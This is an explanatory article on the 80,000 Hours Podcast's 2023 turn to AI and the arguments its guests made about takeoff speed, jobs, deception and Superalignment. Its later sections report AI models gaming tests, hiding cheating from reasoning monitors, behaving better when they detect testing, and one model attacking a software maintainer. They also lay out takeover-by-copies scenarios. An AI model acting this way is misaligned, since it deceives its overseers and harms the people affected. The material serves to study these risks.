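# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on AI in 2023, after ChatGPT

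## The show and its turn to AI in 2023

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show about the world's most serious problems and, since 2025, mostly about artificial intelligence. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good through their careers, and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. The organisation has its roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as possible. Until April 2025 it was a project of Effective Ventures, the group that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a 2024 survey of the movement, which 80,000 Hours cited in a review of its work, 59% of respondents said the organisation was important in getting them involved.

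The podcast's first episode came out in June 2017, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Rob Wiblin, an economist by training and head of research at 80,000 Hours in 2023, has hosted most of the interviews. Luisa Rodriguez, who had helped research the philosopher Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, joined as second host, and Keiran Harris produced the show. Usually one host talks with one guest for about three hours, and a full transcript goes online with the episode. The September 2023 interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was shorter, at 59 minutes.

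A three-hour interview leaves room for definitions, objections and probabilities, but the numbers guests give vary a good deal in quality. In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in May 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI forecasts, guessed that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run perhaps a million copies of it, then added that the figure might be lower. He later added a note to the transcript, not included in the audio, warning that one vivid example of an AI turning on people was an illustration and not a likely course of events.

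### Terms the guests use

AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human ability. Davidson measures it as the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100%.

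Forecasts of this kind rely heavily on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, which researchers often count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms by measuring how much compute the same result would have required with the algorithms of a fixed earlier year. If a new algorithm needs half the arithmetic for the same result, a developer's effective compute doubles on the same chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

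Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The usual method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters compare sample answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in August 2023, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explained that RLHF works only while people can tell which answer is better. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge AI work that is too hard for them to check unaided. Leike gave the example of someone who could never find all the bugs in a large program but can still confirm one that an AI assistant has pointed out.

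Researchers use two further methods to look for problems in existing AI systems. Interpretability research involves examining a neural network's internals to try to work out what it is computing, and red teaming involves testing a system by deliberately looking for harmful or unintended behaviour. The term "moral status" comes up when guests discuss whether AI systems might have feelings. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that it can be wronged.

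### Why the hosts turned to AI

The podcast gave AI a larger share of its airtime in 2023. 80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, and the show had interviewed alignment researchers from its early years. In April 2023 the organisation still described the podcast as conversations about "the world's most pressing problems", and the show's latest guests had talked about climate policy, perfectionism, cancer and the abolition of slavery.

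Wiblin said in his introduction to the Davidson interview in May that the show had released only two episodes about AI in six months. Going by the feed, these were interviews with Richard Ngo of OpenAI in December 2022 and the philosopher Robert Long in March 2023. ChatGPT had appeared at the end of November 2022, so this slow period covered almost exactly the months in which the public took notice. Wiblin blamed the time it takes to come up with an episode, find a guest, record and edit.

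Wiblin then gave his own view, which was unusual for the show. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that he and his listeners would be killed by AI systems or live to see humanity unintentionally lose control of its future. He also doubted that children born in 2023, or at least their own children, would have paying jobs. He thought surveys of experts and the public were converging on a similar level of worry, though he cited none in the introduction. The 10% figure is a personal estimate that isn't based on a model, and it is best read as explaining why he rearranged the podcast's schedule.

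By August the show had released so many AI episodes that Wiblin felt he owed subscribers an explanation. He said that he, Rodriguez and Harris had realized in March how much had happened in AI that the show had never discussed, and they had been working through the backlog since. (OpenAI released GPT-4 that month.) He asked listeners who did not care for the subject to stay, and promised that roughly half the episodes over the next year would be about AI and the rest would be unrelated to it.

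### The 2023 episodes

The table lists the 2023 episodes that were mainly about AI systems, based on their titles and the show's summaries. It leaves out reissues, article readings and episodes of the sister show, 80k After Hours.

| Month | No. | Guest | Host | Guest's employer at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 146 | Robert Long | Rodriguez | Center for AI Safety | Whether language models are conscious |
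| May | 150 | Tom Davidson | Rodriguez | Open Philanthropy | Takeoff speed |
| May | 151 | Ajeya Cotra | Wiblin | Open Philanthropy | Models that learn to deceive |
| June | 154 | Rohin Shah | Wiblin | Google DeepMind | The cases for worry and for doubt |
| June | 155 | Lennart Heim | Wiblin | Centre for the Governance of AI | Controlling access to compute |
| July | 156 | Markus Anderljung | Rodriguez | Centre for the Governance of AI | Regulating frontier models |
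| July | 157 | Ezra Klein | Wiblin | *The New York Times* | What Washington could do |
| July | 158 | Holden Karnofsky | Wiblin | Open Philanthropy | Takeover without superintelligence |
| August | 159 | Jan Leike | Wiblin | OpenAI | Aligning superintelligence |
| August | 161 | Michael Webb | Rodriguez | Starting Quantum Leap; billed as of DeepMind, the British government and Stanford | Jobs and inequality |
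| September | 162 | Mustafa Suleyman | Wiblin | Inflection AI | Containing AI |
| October | 166 | Tantum Collins | Wiblin | Formerly the White House and DeepMind | AI policy from the inside |
| November | 173 | Jeff Sebo | Rodriguez | New York University | Moral status of digital minds |
| December | 176 | Nathan Labenz | Wiblin | Waymark (founder) and *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast | Red teaming GPT-4, and OpenAI |

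That makes 14 of 32 episodes, or 44%. The total comes from 80,000 Hours' *Special podcast holiday release*, a compilation with one highlight from each of the year's episodes. The episode numbering, which runs from 144 to 176, gives 33, and the organisation's later review gives 31, but neither changes the share much. The closest call among the episodes left out is an October interview with the historian Ian Morris on whether deep history points to an intelligence explosion. Including it would bring the count to 15.

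The show's AI episodes in 2023 were concentrated in the summer. Ten of the thirteen episodes from the Davidson interview to the Suleyman one were about AI, six of them in a row, compared with three of the year's other fourteen. In the autumn the show went back to lead paint, air pollution and alternative proteins, and gave AI a smaller share of episodes than the half Wiblin had promised.

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, is not in the table, although podcast apps can make his interview look like a 2023 episode. At the start of September 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) published a separate feed of ten key AI episodes from different years, all with September 2023 upload dates. Christiano's is third, between Cotra's and Shah's, and the feed also includes Davidson's. But Christiano's was recorded in October 2018, when he worked at OpenAI. An 80,000 Hours guest index, kept up to July 2026, lists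 only two interviews with him, numbers 44 and 62, both recorded years before ChatGPT came out.

The conversation was recorded in 2018, so nothing in it could be a reaction to GPT-4. At the time, Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually rather than explosively. In November 2026 80,000 Hours carried his Hinton Lectures on the show, in which he expects much faster gains in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research.

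### Who got invited, and who paid

Three of the fourteen guests, Davidson, Cotra and Karnofsky, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Joe Carlsmith, whose May interview was mainly about philosophical confusion, also worked there. Open Philanthropy was the largest financial supporter of 80,000 Hours. The show's summary of the Karnofsky episode disclosed both this and the fact that Karnofsky's wife was president of Anthropic, an AI company. 80,000 Hours' page *Why you might consider switching careers* reproduces the summary. The encyclopaedia article *80,000 Hours* puts the grantmaker's donations at more than $20 million up to 2025 and names Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna as the couple who provided the money.

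None of this is evidence that the funder picked guests, and all three were obvious people to invite. But Davidson, Cotra and Karnofsky were colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their views separately. Together with the two guests from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the three who worked at AI companies, they made up eight of the fourteen guests, and those eight came from five organisations. People mostly take jobs in such places because they already believe that advanced AI is coming and matters a great deal.

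People within that circle disagreed. Shah told Wiblin that nobody had very compelling arguments that AI would be dangerous by default, or safe by default. Klein approached the subject as a reporter and Webb as an economist. Still, the show billed none of the fourteen episodes as a case against the risk.

Readers pointed this out at the time. In September 2023 the hosts asked EA Forum users to suggest guests, warning that they followed up fewer than 5% of proposals (Rodriguez and Wiblin, 2023, *Who should we interview for The 80,000 Hours Podcast?*). The commenter JWS proposed Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who doubts that human-level AI is near. Max Nadeau listed economists who might cast doubt on Davidson's claims about growth, including Daron Acemoglu, Chad Jones and Matt Clancy. JWS later doubted that critics of effective altruism would be invited soon,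 citing a 2019 interview in which the host and the economist Glen Weyl had talked past each other, but called this only an impression.

Sebo, the subject of the most upvoted suggestion in the thread, was on the show two months later. By July 2026 the guest index included Clancy, but not Mitchell, Acemoglu or Jones. In November 2026 the feed carried an interview from another podcast with Jeremie Harris, who runs the AI policy firm Gladstone AI and claims that Open Philanthropy discouraged outsiders from briefing Washington about AI. The show's notes identified Open Philanthropy as 80,000 Hours' largest funder and warned that others may remember the history differently.

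### The audience, and what the show became

80,000 Hours estimates that people listened to the podcast for about 275,000 hours in 2022, 306,000 in 2023 and 375,000 in 2024. Growth slowed from 40% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. Subscribers on the main platforms rose from about 61,000 to 78,000 over 2023. Neither measure is good evidence of how the turn to AI affected the audience, because the organisation was also spending heavily on advertising, and it attributes the faster growth in 2024 to video.

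The lasting change came two years later, on 20 March 2025, when the chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025), announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, which it thought companies might plausibly build by 2030. The version on the organisation's own site, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), promised to keep old material online but set a much higher bar for new material unrelated to AGI. It also singled out the podcast as a programme that had been "covering a variety of topics", which describes the episodes of autumn 2023 reasonably well. In November 2025 Michelle Hutchinson (2025), the podcast's new head of strategy, wrote in *Changes to the 80k podcast* that she expected around 80% of episodes to focus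 on AI, and put the audience at about 127,000 subscribers.

Several long-time listeners disliked the result. Matt Lerner, replying to Hutchinson, said that he listened much less than before and shared episodes much less often with people outside effective altruism, who might once have started listening for the episodes on vaccines and then stayed for those on AI. Yarrow Bouchard asked for prominent skeptics of current AI methods, such as François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. Wiblin largely agreed. He wrote that he had begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive, and that he wanted more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics. But he argued that a less interesting show could do more good if it gave useful material to people who already had influence over AI.

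As of November 2026, the feed advertises "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won’t hear anywhere else", and Zershaaneh Qureshi and Tom Reed have joined Wiblin and Rodriguez as hosts. The hosts now also make short videos in which they argue a case themselves. In one from that month, Wiblin proposed that AI companies be allowed to use a model internally only if it had finished training at least six months earlier.

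## Models and arguments about fast progress, jobs and deception

Wiblin's proposed six-month delay is meant to address the worry that AI companies will use their newest models to build better ones, and that progress will then be too fast for anyone to check. Tom Davidson gave numerical estimates for this scenario in his May 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, drawing on his draft report on takeoff speeds.

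### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's measure of takeoff speed, from the 20% mark to the 100% mark, depends on his definition of a cognitive task, which is any task that a person could do remotely. Driving qualifies, because the hard part is deciding what the car should do, but carrying boxes does not.

He weighted tasks by what people earned for doing them in 2020. If drivers worldwide earned $2 trillion a year, about 2% of world output, AI that could do all driving would score 2%. He fixed the weights to one year because automating a task makes it cheaper, which can shrink its share of the economy. Farming once made up nearly the whole economy and now makes up less than 5%, so current prices might suggest that farm machinery had achieved very little. Both thresholds measure what AI could do, whether or not any employer has adopted it.

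Davidson then assumed that, with enough compute, AGI could have been trained using the algorithms of 2020. His median estimate of the compute needed was 10³⁶ FLOP, a trillion times what developers had used for the largest language models with published figures. He took this number from *Biological Anchors*, a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that compared neural networks with the human brain, so the two forecasts are not independent. By the time of the interview he thought the number was too high, mainly because GPT-4 was better than he had expected. A lower number would bring AGI closer and, he argued, also speed up the last stage of progress, because companies would reach the 20% mark while training runs were still fairly cheap and could quickly spend ten or a hundred times more.

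The most important input is the difficulty gap, Davidson's term for how much more effective compute AGI needs than AI at the 20% mark. His median estimate was 3,000-fold, and he thought anything from tenfold to a millionfold was plausible.

The case for a small gap rests on an analogy with brains. A human's brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that difference may be enough to cross the gap. Similarly, a neural network three times larger might be enough. Training it would take roughly ten times the compute, because developers usually increase the training data along with the size of the network.

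Davidson himself countered that intelligence is not a single quantity, so AI may gain abilities unevenly. Language models learn from text, so they do well at writing emails and badly at running a factory whose workers have never written down what they know. Some jobs also demand far more reliability than others. An AI that is 99% reliable is useless for driving but useful for programming, because a programmer can check its draft. He expected a good deal of this unevenness, which is why his median was so far above ten. He admitted that all the evidence on the gap was limited.

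### Working the arithmetic

To turn the gap into years, Davidson used the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training runs, which he said had been about tenfold a year. He cited three trends. Spending on these runs had tripled each year, the price of compute had halved every two and a half years, and the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at recognising images had halved about every 15 months. Together, these trends give growth of about 6.9-fold a year (3 × 1.32 × 1.74). Davidson later wrote in a note on the transcript that the tenfold figure described AI as a whole, and that the figure for large language models was more like sixfold.

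He also expected AI to speed up its own development before it changed much else, because AI researchers understand their own work, have no customers to win over and mostly produce text and code. He guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of the tasks in the economy, it might do 40% or 50% of those in AI research. He estimated the effect with an economic model in which people move to the tasks AI can't yet do. If AI does half the tasks, researchers can put twice as much effort into the rest, and if it does 90%, ten times as much.

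Over the whole crossing, this made chips and algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Davidson had been treating their combined improvement as threefold a year, which becomes about tenfold at double speed. With spending still tripling each year, effective compute then grows about thirtyfold a year. The trends he quoted imply a slower combined improvement of 2.3-fold a year. At double speed, and with the same growth in spending, effective compute then grows about sixteenfold a year.

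The time to cross the gap at a constant rate is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of yearly growth.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for a 10-fold gap | Years for a 3,000-fold gap | Years for a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (Davidson's note on language models) | 1.3 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 6.9-fold (the three trends) | 1.2 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 10-fold (Davidson's round figure) | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
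| 16-fold (the three trends, with AI's help) | 0.8 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 30-fold (Davidson's figure, with AI's help) | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Davidson combined probability distributions instead of single values, and his median was three years. He gave a 20% to 25% chance that the crossing would take less than a year and about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. The table shows that the answer depends much more on the size of the gap than on the growth rate he rounded up, since replacing 10 with 6.9 adds about eight months. The crossing would take more than ten years only if growth slowed down. Even with a millionfold gap, effective compute would have to grow less than fourfold a year on average. Davidson could imagine this happening if chips reached physical limits when companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars, or if current methods could not produce AGI.

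The feedback from AI research is harder to defend than the rest of the arithmetic. Ten times the effort brings ten times the progress only if researchers' time is the bottleneck. If researchers are mostly waiting for chips to run experiments on, extra AI workers will have to wait too. Davidson himself gave this as a reason why progress in algorithms might slow.

### The dispute over pace since 2023

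Davidson returned to the question with Tom Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They started from the point where AI does all AI research and asked how much progress could come from better software alone. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Starting from full automation avoids the 20% threshold, which is difficult to observe, but the forecast still depends on a guess about how quickly good ideas run out.

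There is now some direct evidence of the feedback loop Davidson described, though the gain was small. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that a system built on its Gemini models had found a way to run one important part of Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by contrast, reports a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran the trial with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers believed that the tools had made them 20% faster, which is a reason for some suspicion about people's impressions of how much AI is speeding up their research.

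The tools have improved a lot since then. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described converting about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's model. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. However, much research has no working original to check results against, as a code conversion does.

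Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They see a widening gap between tasks whose results someone can verify and open-ended ones, and expect how quickly people and organisations change to determine how quickly AI has effects. Davidson had accepted in 2023 that adoption would lag, but thought it would lag least inside AI companies. His disagreement with them is largely about how much of AI research consists of work whose results a computer can check.

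The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical of short timelines. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Davidson had told 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to see how AGI could fail to arrive by 2040.

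### Webb on jobs and inequality

The economist Michael Webb also talked mainly about slow adoption in his August 2023 interview, *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023). Electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach half of their eventual users. Inventors had automated the telephone exchange by 1892, but the number of human operators in America did not peak until 1920, because small exchanges would have saved too little in wages to justify new equipment.

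Automation can add jobs. Cash machines reduced the number of staff each bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open, and banks opened so many that total branch employment rose. Webb said the people who lose most are older workers in towns with one large employer, whose pay often falls permanently by about 25% when that employer closes.

For evidence on inequality, Webb compared jobs' exposure to different technologies, meaning how much of the work each technology could do. Robots mostly affected low-paid jobs, and software affected those in the middle. Exposure to AI rose with pay, peaked at about the 88th percentile among people such as lawyers and accountants, and then fell. This suggests that AI could narrow pay gaps, but these professions have the strongest lobbies, and Webb expected them to defend themselves.

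One of the clearest declines so far has been in lower-paid call centre work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots. That doesn't prove chatbots caused it, but it fits Webb's view that exposed workers without a professional body would feel the effects first.

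### Cotra on how training might reward deception

Ajeya Cotra focused on what kind of AI this fast progress would produce. In her interview, released in May 2023, she compared humanity to an eight-year-old orphan who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no adult he can trust and can judge applicants only by interviews and trial work.

Three kinds of applicant would do well: saints, who want what is best for the child; sycophants, who want him to say that they did a good job; and schemers, who have plans of their own and behave well until they control the money. Cotra pointed out that the analogy is imperfect because developers do not choose between finished candidates. They adjust one model little by little, and might be able to make it safe along the way.

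Wiblin asked why training wouldn't just produce a Saint, since honesty seems less complicated than deceit. Cotra answered that people make mistakes when deciding what to approve. If the company has a bad quarter, and the Saint reports it while a Sycophant hides it, the child concludes that the Sycophant is the better manager. Similarly, an AI that secretly uses more computing power than it is allowed could win approval because its results would look better than those of a model that followed the rules.

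Catching only some of a model's deceit might not make it honest. Cotra imagined a model that cheats on a programming task by copying the answers to the tests, and also falsifies some financial records. Its trainers notice only the copying and penalise it. The model has learned something about which tricks people notice, and the falsified records have still earned it a reward. Some researchers think that a model punished early and often would pick up a general habit of honesty, as children do. Others fear that one mistake in 10,000 would be enough to favour deceit. Cotra was unsure which view was right and wanted experiments on the question.

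She also expected models to develop situational awareness, meaning they would know that they were AI systems in training and what their trainers wanted to see. Such a model could pass a safety test even if it would behave badly elsewhere. To reduce the danger, she suggested rewarding models for plans that people can understand instead of results that look good, and rewarding other models for finding flaws in those plans. But developers would then have to give up good strategies that the AI could not explain.

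### Experiments on cheating

Cotra's programming example has since come true almost exactly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks with automated tests, and it learned to make the tests pass without doing the work. A weaker model that read the first model's written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Cotra had feared this outcome, which arose because cheating that escaped the monitor still earned full marks.

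*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads, using six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tests agents one at a time could miss this spread.

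Other results support Cotra's point about situational awareness. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid secretly breaking rules, which cut such behaviour from 13% of test runs to 0.4% (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). But the model behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

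The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) covers a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although it often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful. Cotra had predicted this kind of gap between knowing what people want and acting on it.

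In these experiments, though, the models mostly misbehaved in ways that helped with the task they were given. A Sycophant would act this way, and so might a model that has no stable aims and copies what it sees. A Schemer would need to keep a goal of its own across many different tasks and hide it until it had a good opportunity, and none of these studies shows that ordinary training produces such a model. The results are consistent with Rohin Shah's doubts about whether misalignment is the default.

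### Karnofsky on takeover by numbers

Holden Karnofsky thought arguments about superintelligence were putting people off. In Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), he said the whole case for extreme concern works even if AI never becomes smarter than the most capable humans. People can copy AI systems, and the copies can find ways to run more copies on the same chips. If enough copies had aims that differed from ours, humans could lose control simply by being outnumbered. Davidson had estimated that a company that trained AGI could immediately run about 100 million copies on the chips it had used for training. In a later episode, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that this many copies of Claude would be almost like the whole working population of the United States.

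To take over, the many AI copies would also have to want similar things and work together. In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, safe AIs could outnumber dangerous ones, and huge numbers of human-level AIs might do the equivalent of thousands of years of alignment research in a few months, an idea close to Jan Leike's plan at OpenAI. Karnofsky was uncomfortable with relying on untrusted systems to make themselves trustworthy, but thought it might work. He also didn't accept that a takeover would necessarily kill everyone, since the AIs might have to give up very little to let humans live well on one planet.

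His playbook had four parts:

- **Alignment research.** He especially wanted researchers to create deceptive models deliberately, while they were too weak to do harm, and test remedies on them.
- **Standards and monitoring.** Companies would test for dangerous abilities and, if they found early signs, would not train anything larger until they could show that it was safe. Karnofsky thought this would give companies a commercial reason to work on safety.
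- **A successful and careful AI company.** It could pay for safety research, influence regulation and use its best models to make later ones safer. It could also make things worse by speeding up the race.
- **Information security.** A government that stole a finished model would avoid the cost of training it and could remove its safety training.

Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where his wife is president, and so went to work on the third part himself. He returned to the show in October 2025 for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on unexploited opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), and said that safety work had changed from frustrating theory into a long list of concrete projects that people could start at once. He also defended Anthropic's decision to keep building frontier models. He told Wiblin that if the company slowed down, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better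 chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit. That may well be true of some rivals, but any company in a race can make the same argument, and Karnofsky was making it about his own employer.

### Carlsmith on following an argument somewhere strange

Most of these arguments lead by plausible steps to a conclusion that few people would accept if they heard it first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris's *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (May 2023). His examples were stranger than AI takeover, and included whether we live in a simulation and whether our decisions can affect the past. He and Wiblin asked whether such conclusions should make people give less attention to philosophy, and how to cope with feeling out of one's depth.

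In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith split the case for AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held. None was below 40%, but multiplied together they came to about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Splitting a long argument this way helps readers see where they disagree, though it can't reveal a step that everyone has missed.

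In 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, Carlsmith advised people who suspect they are missing something that large to put future generations in a better position to work it out, with more time and knowledge than we have. This favours the proposals above that would be useful under many different views of the future. Karnofsky recommended information security for this reason. Whichever danger from AI worries people most, they have reason to want powerful models protected from theft.

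## First-hand accounts from AI companies and government

By the time Karnofsky's interview came out, OpenAI had assigned a team to get AI to do alignment research. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, described the project to Wiblin in August 2023. He knew what the company had tried and promised, which outsiders could only guess at. He was also recruiting, and told listeners that he needed a manager.

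### Leike's plan for Superalignment

OpenAI announced the project, called Superalignment, in July 2023. RLHF depends on people being able to judge a model's answers. Leike told 80,000 Hours that it could also teach models to avoid only the mistakes raters notice, when developers want them to avoid every mistake the models know about. Both behaviors fit the training data equally well. RLHF can even make a model less truthful, because raters reward false statements they believe and can't reliably reward true ones they know nothing about.

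Leike did not claim to know how to align a superintelligence, and thought the problem might be too hard for anyone alive. He wanted to start by aligning a system about as capable as the best human alignment researchers. That system would help people align a slightly more capable successor, which would help with the next, and people would check and publish the results at each step. Leike expected AI that could do alignment research to arrive anyway, so the team's job was to make that AI trustworthy rather than to build it first. A misaligned one could deliberately recommend faulty safety methods.

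Leike's best evidence was for scalable oversight. In a randomised trial at OpenAI, people looked for flaws in summaries, and those who saw critiques written by GPT-3.5 found 50% more of them. The critiques did not have to be reliable, because people could ignore the bad ones. For work so hard that even experts miss the flaws, Leike suggested planting bugs in code and counting how many of the bugs people found with AI help.

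He also wanted to know how models generalise from weak supervision. The team planned to train a strong model on answers from a weaker one and see whether the strong model performed better than the weaker one, which stood in for a human supervisor. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the first results in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. With a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to the real problem.

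In its interpretability research, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2. Given the words that activated a neuron, GPT-4 wrote an explanation, which was then scored by how well it could be used to predict the neuron's activity on new text. One neuron, for example, responded to Canada. Leike said that most of the explanations were poor, partly because a single neuron often has several functions. He liked the method because it covered the whole network and could improve with more compute.

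Leike insisted on keeping the methods for training a model separate from those for checking it. If developers trained a model until their interpretability tools no longer found signs of deception, they might only have taught it to evade the tools. Baker and colleagues later saw something similar when a model they penalised kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Leike worried more about measuring alignment than about improving it, since he doubted that anyone would release a model they knew to be dangerous. To test the checks, he planned to deliberately train some models to deceive.

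### The pledge and the objections

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Leike explained that "secured" covered all the compute the company had access to or had ordered. The pledge was therefore a fixed amount, and would shrink as a share of OpenAI's compute as the company bought more. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, for example, the pledged amount would have been 2.5% of it by July 2026. Other groups at OpenAI working on the problem could also use some of the compute, not only Leike's team.

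The goal was to solve the main technical problems within four years, by July 2027. Leike called this a compromise between not knowing how much time there was and wanting an ambitious deadline that the team might meet. A listener asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on more capable AI even faster. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, which it increased by far more than threefold. That was a reasonable way to judge OpenAI's effort, but it did not answer the listener's question.

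Wiblin asked how people who couldn't solve alignment themselves would know whether an AI's solution was any good. Leike answered that checking is usually easier than doing. People can choose a good phone without being able to build one, and everyone can see who won a football match. His plan depends heavily on this claim. Football is an easy case because a match ends with a score, while a flaw in an alignment paper might stay hidden until someone relied on the result. Leike himself pointed out that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades.

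Wiblin also objected that a model could understand what people want without caring about it. Leike agreed that this was the central problem, but thought the understanding was a useful start. He was also encouraged by how well RLHF had worked so far. People had preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger.

Another danger was that models would learn to escape from a company's computers, or to design weapons, before they were much help with alignment. Leike expected the useful abilities to come first, though he wanted developers to test for the dangerous ones. He thought the best argument against his approach was that automated research might come too late. If the team had no solution when one was needed, it would publish its evidence and argue that all the leading companies should slow down.

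OpenAI's leaders could still ignore such a warning for commercial reasons. Leike said that the decision would not be his, and that the company's nonprofit board could refuse to release a model even if it would make money.

### What happened to the team

Leike and Sutskever both resigned in May 2024. In a statement quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, Leike wrote that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He also complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a blog history of the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported in Fortune that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold the team's work into its wider research. The project was planned to run for four years and had lasted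 ten months.

Several reports support Leike's complaint about compute, though they rely on unnamed sources. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. According to Quartz's summary of that article, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. A team member quoted by the news site OODA Loop said the company often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

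The size of the shortfall is less certain. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, puts the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute. If that is a share of all the compute OpenAI had by 2024, it can't be compared directly with 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. But according to both Leike and the reports, his team was short of compute.

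More safety staff left, and by August nearly half of those working on AGI safety had gone, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Leike joined Anthropic and continued his alignment research there.

### Labenz and the OpenAI board

OpenAI's board, which Leike had mentioned as a safeguard, removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and three directors left the board. Nathan Labenz had dealt with one board member a year earlier, and he gave his account on his own podcast five days after the removal. Wiblin replayed much of that account in the December episode and questioned Labenz about it.

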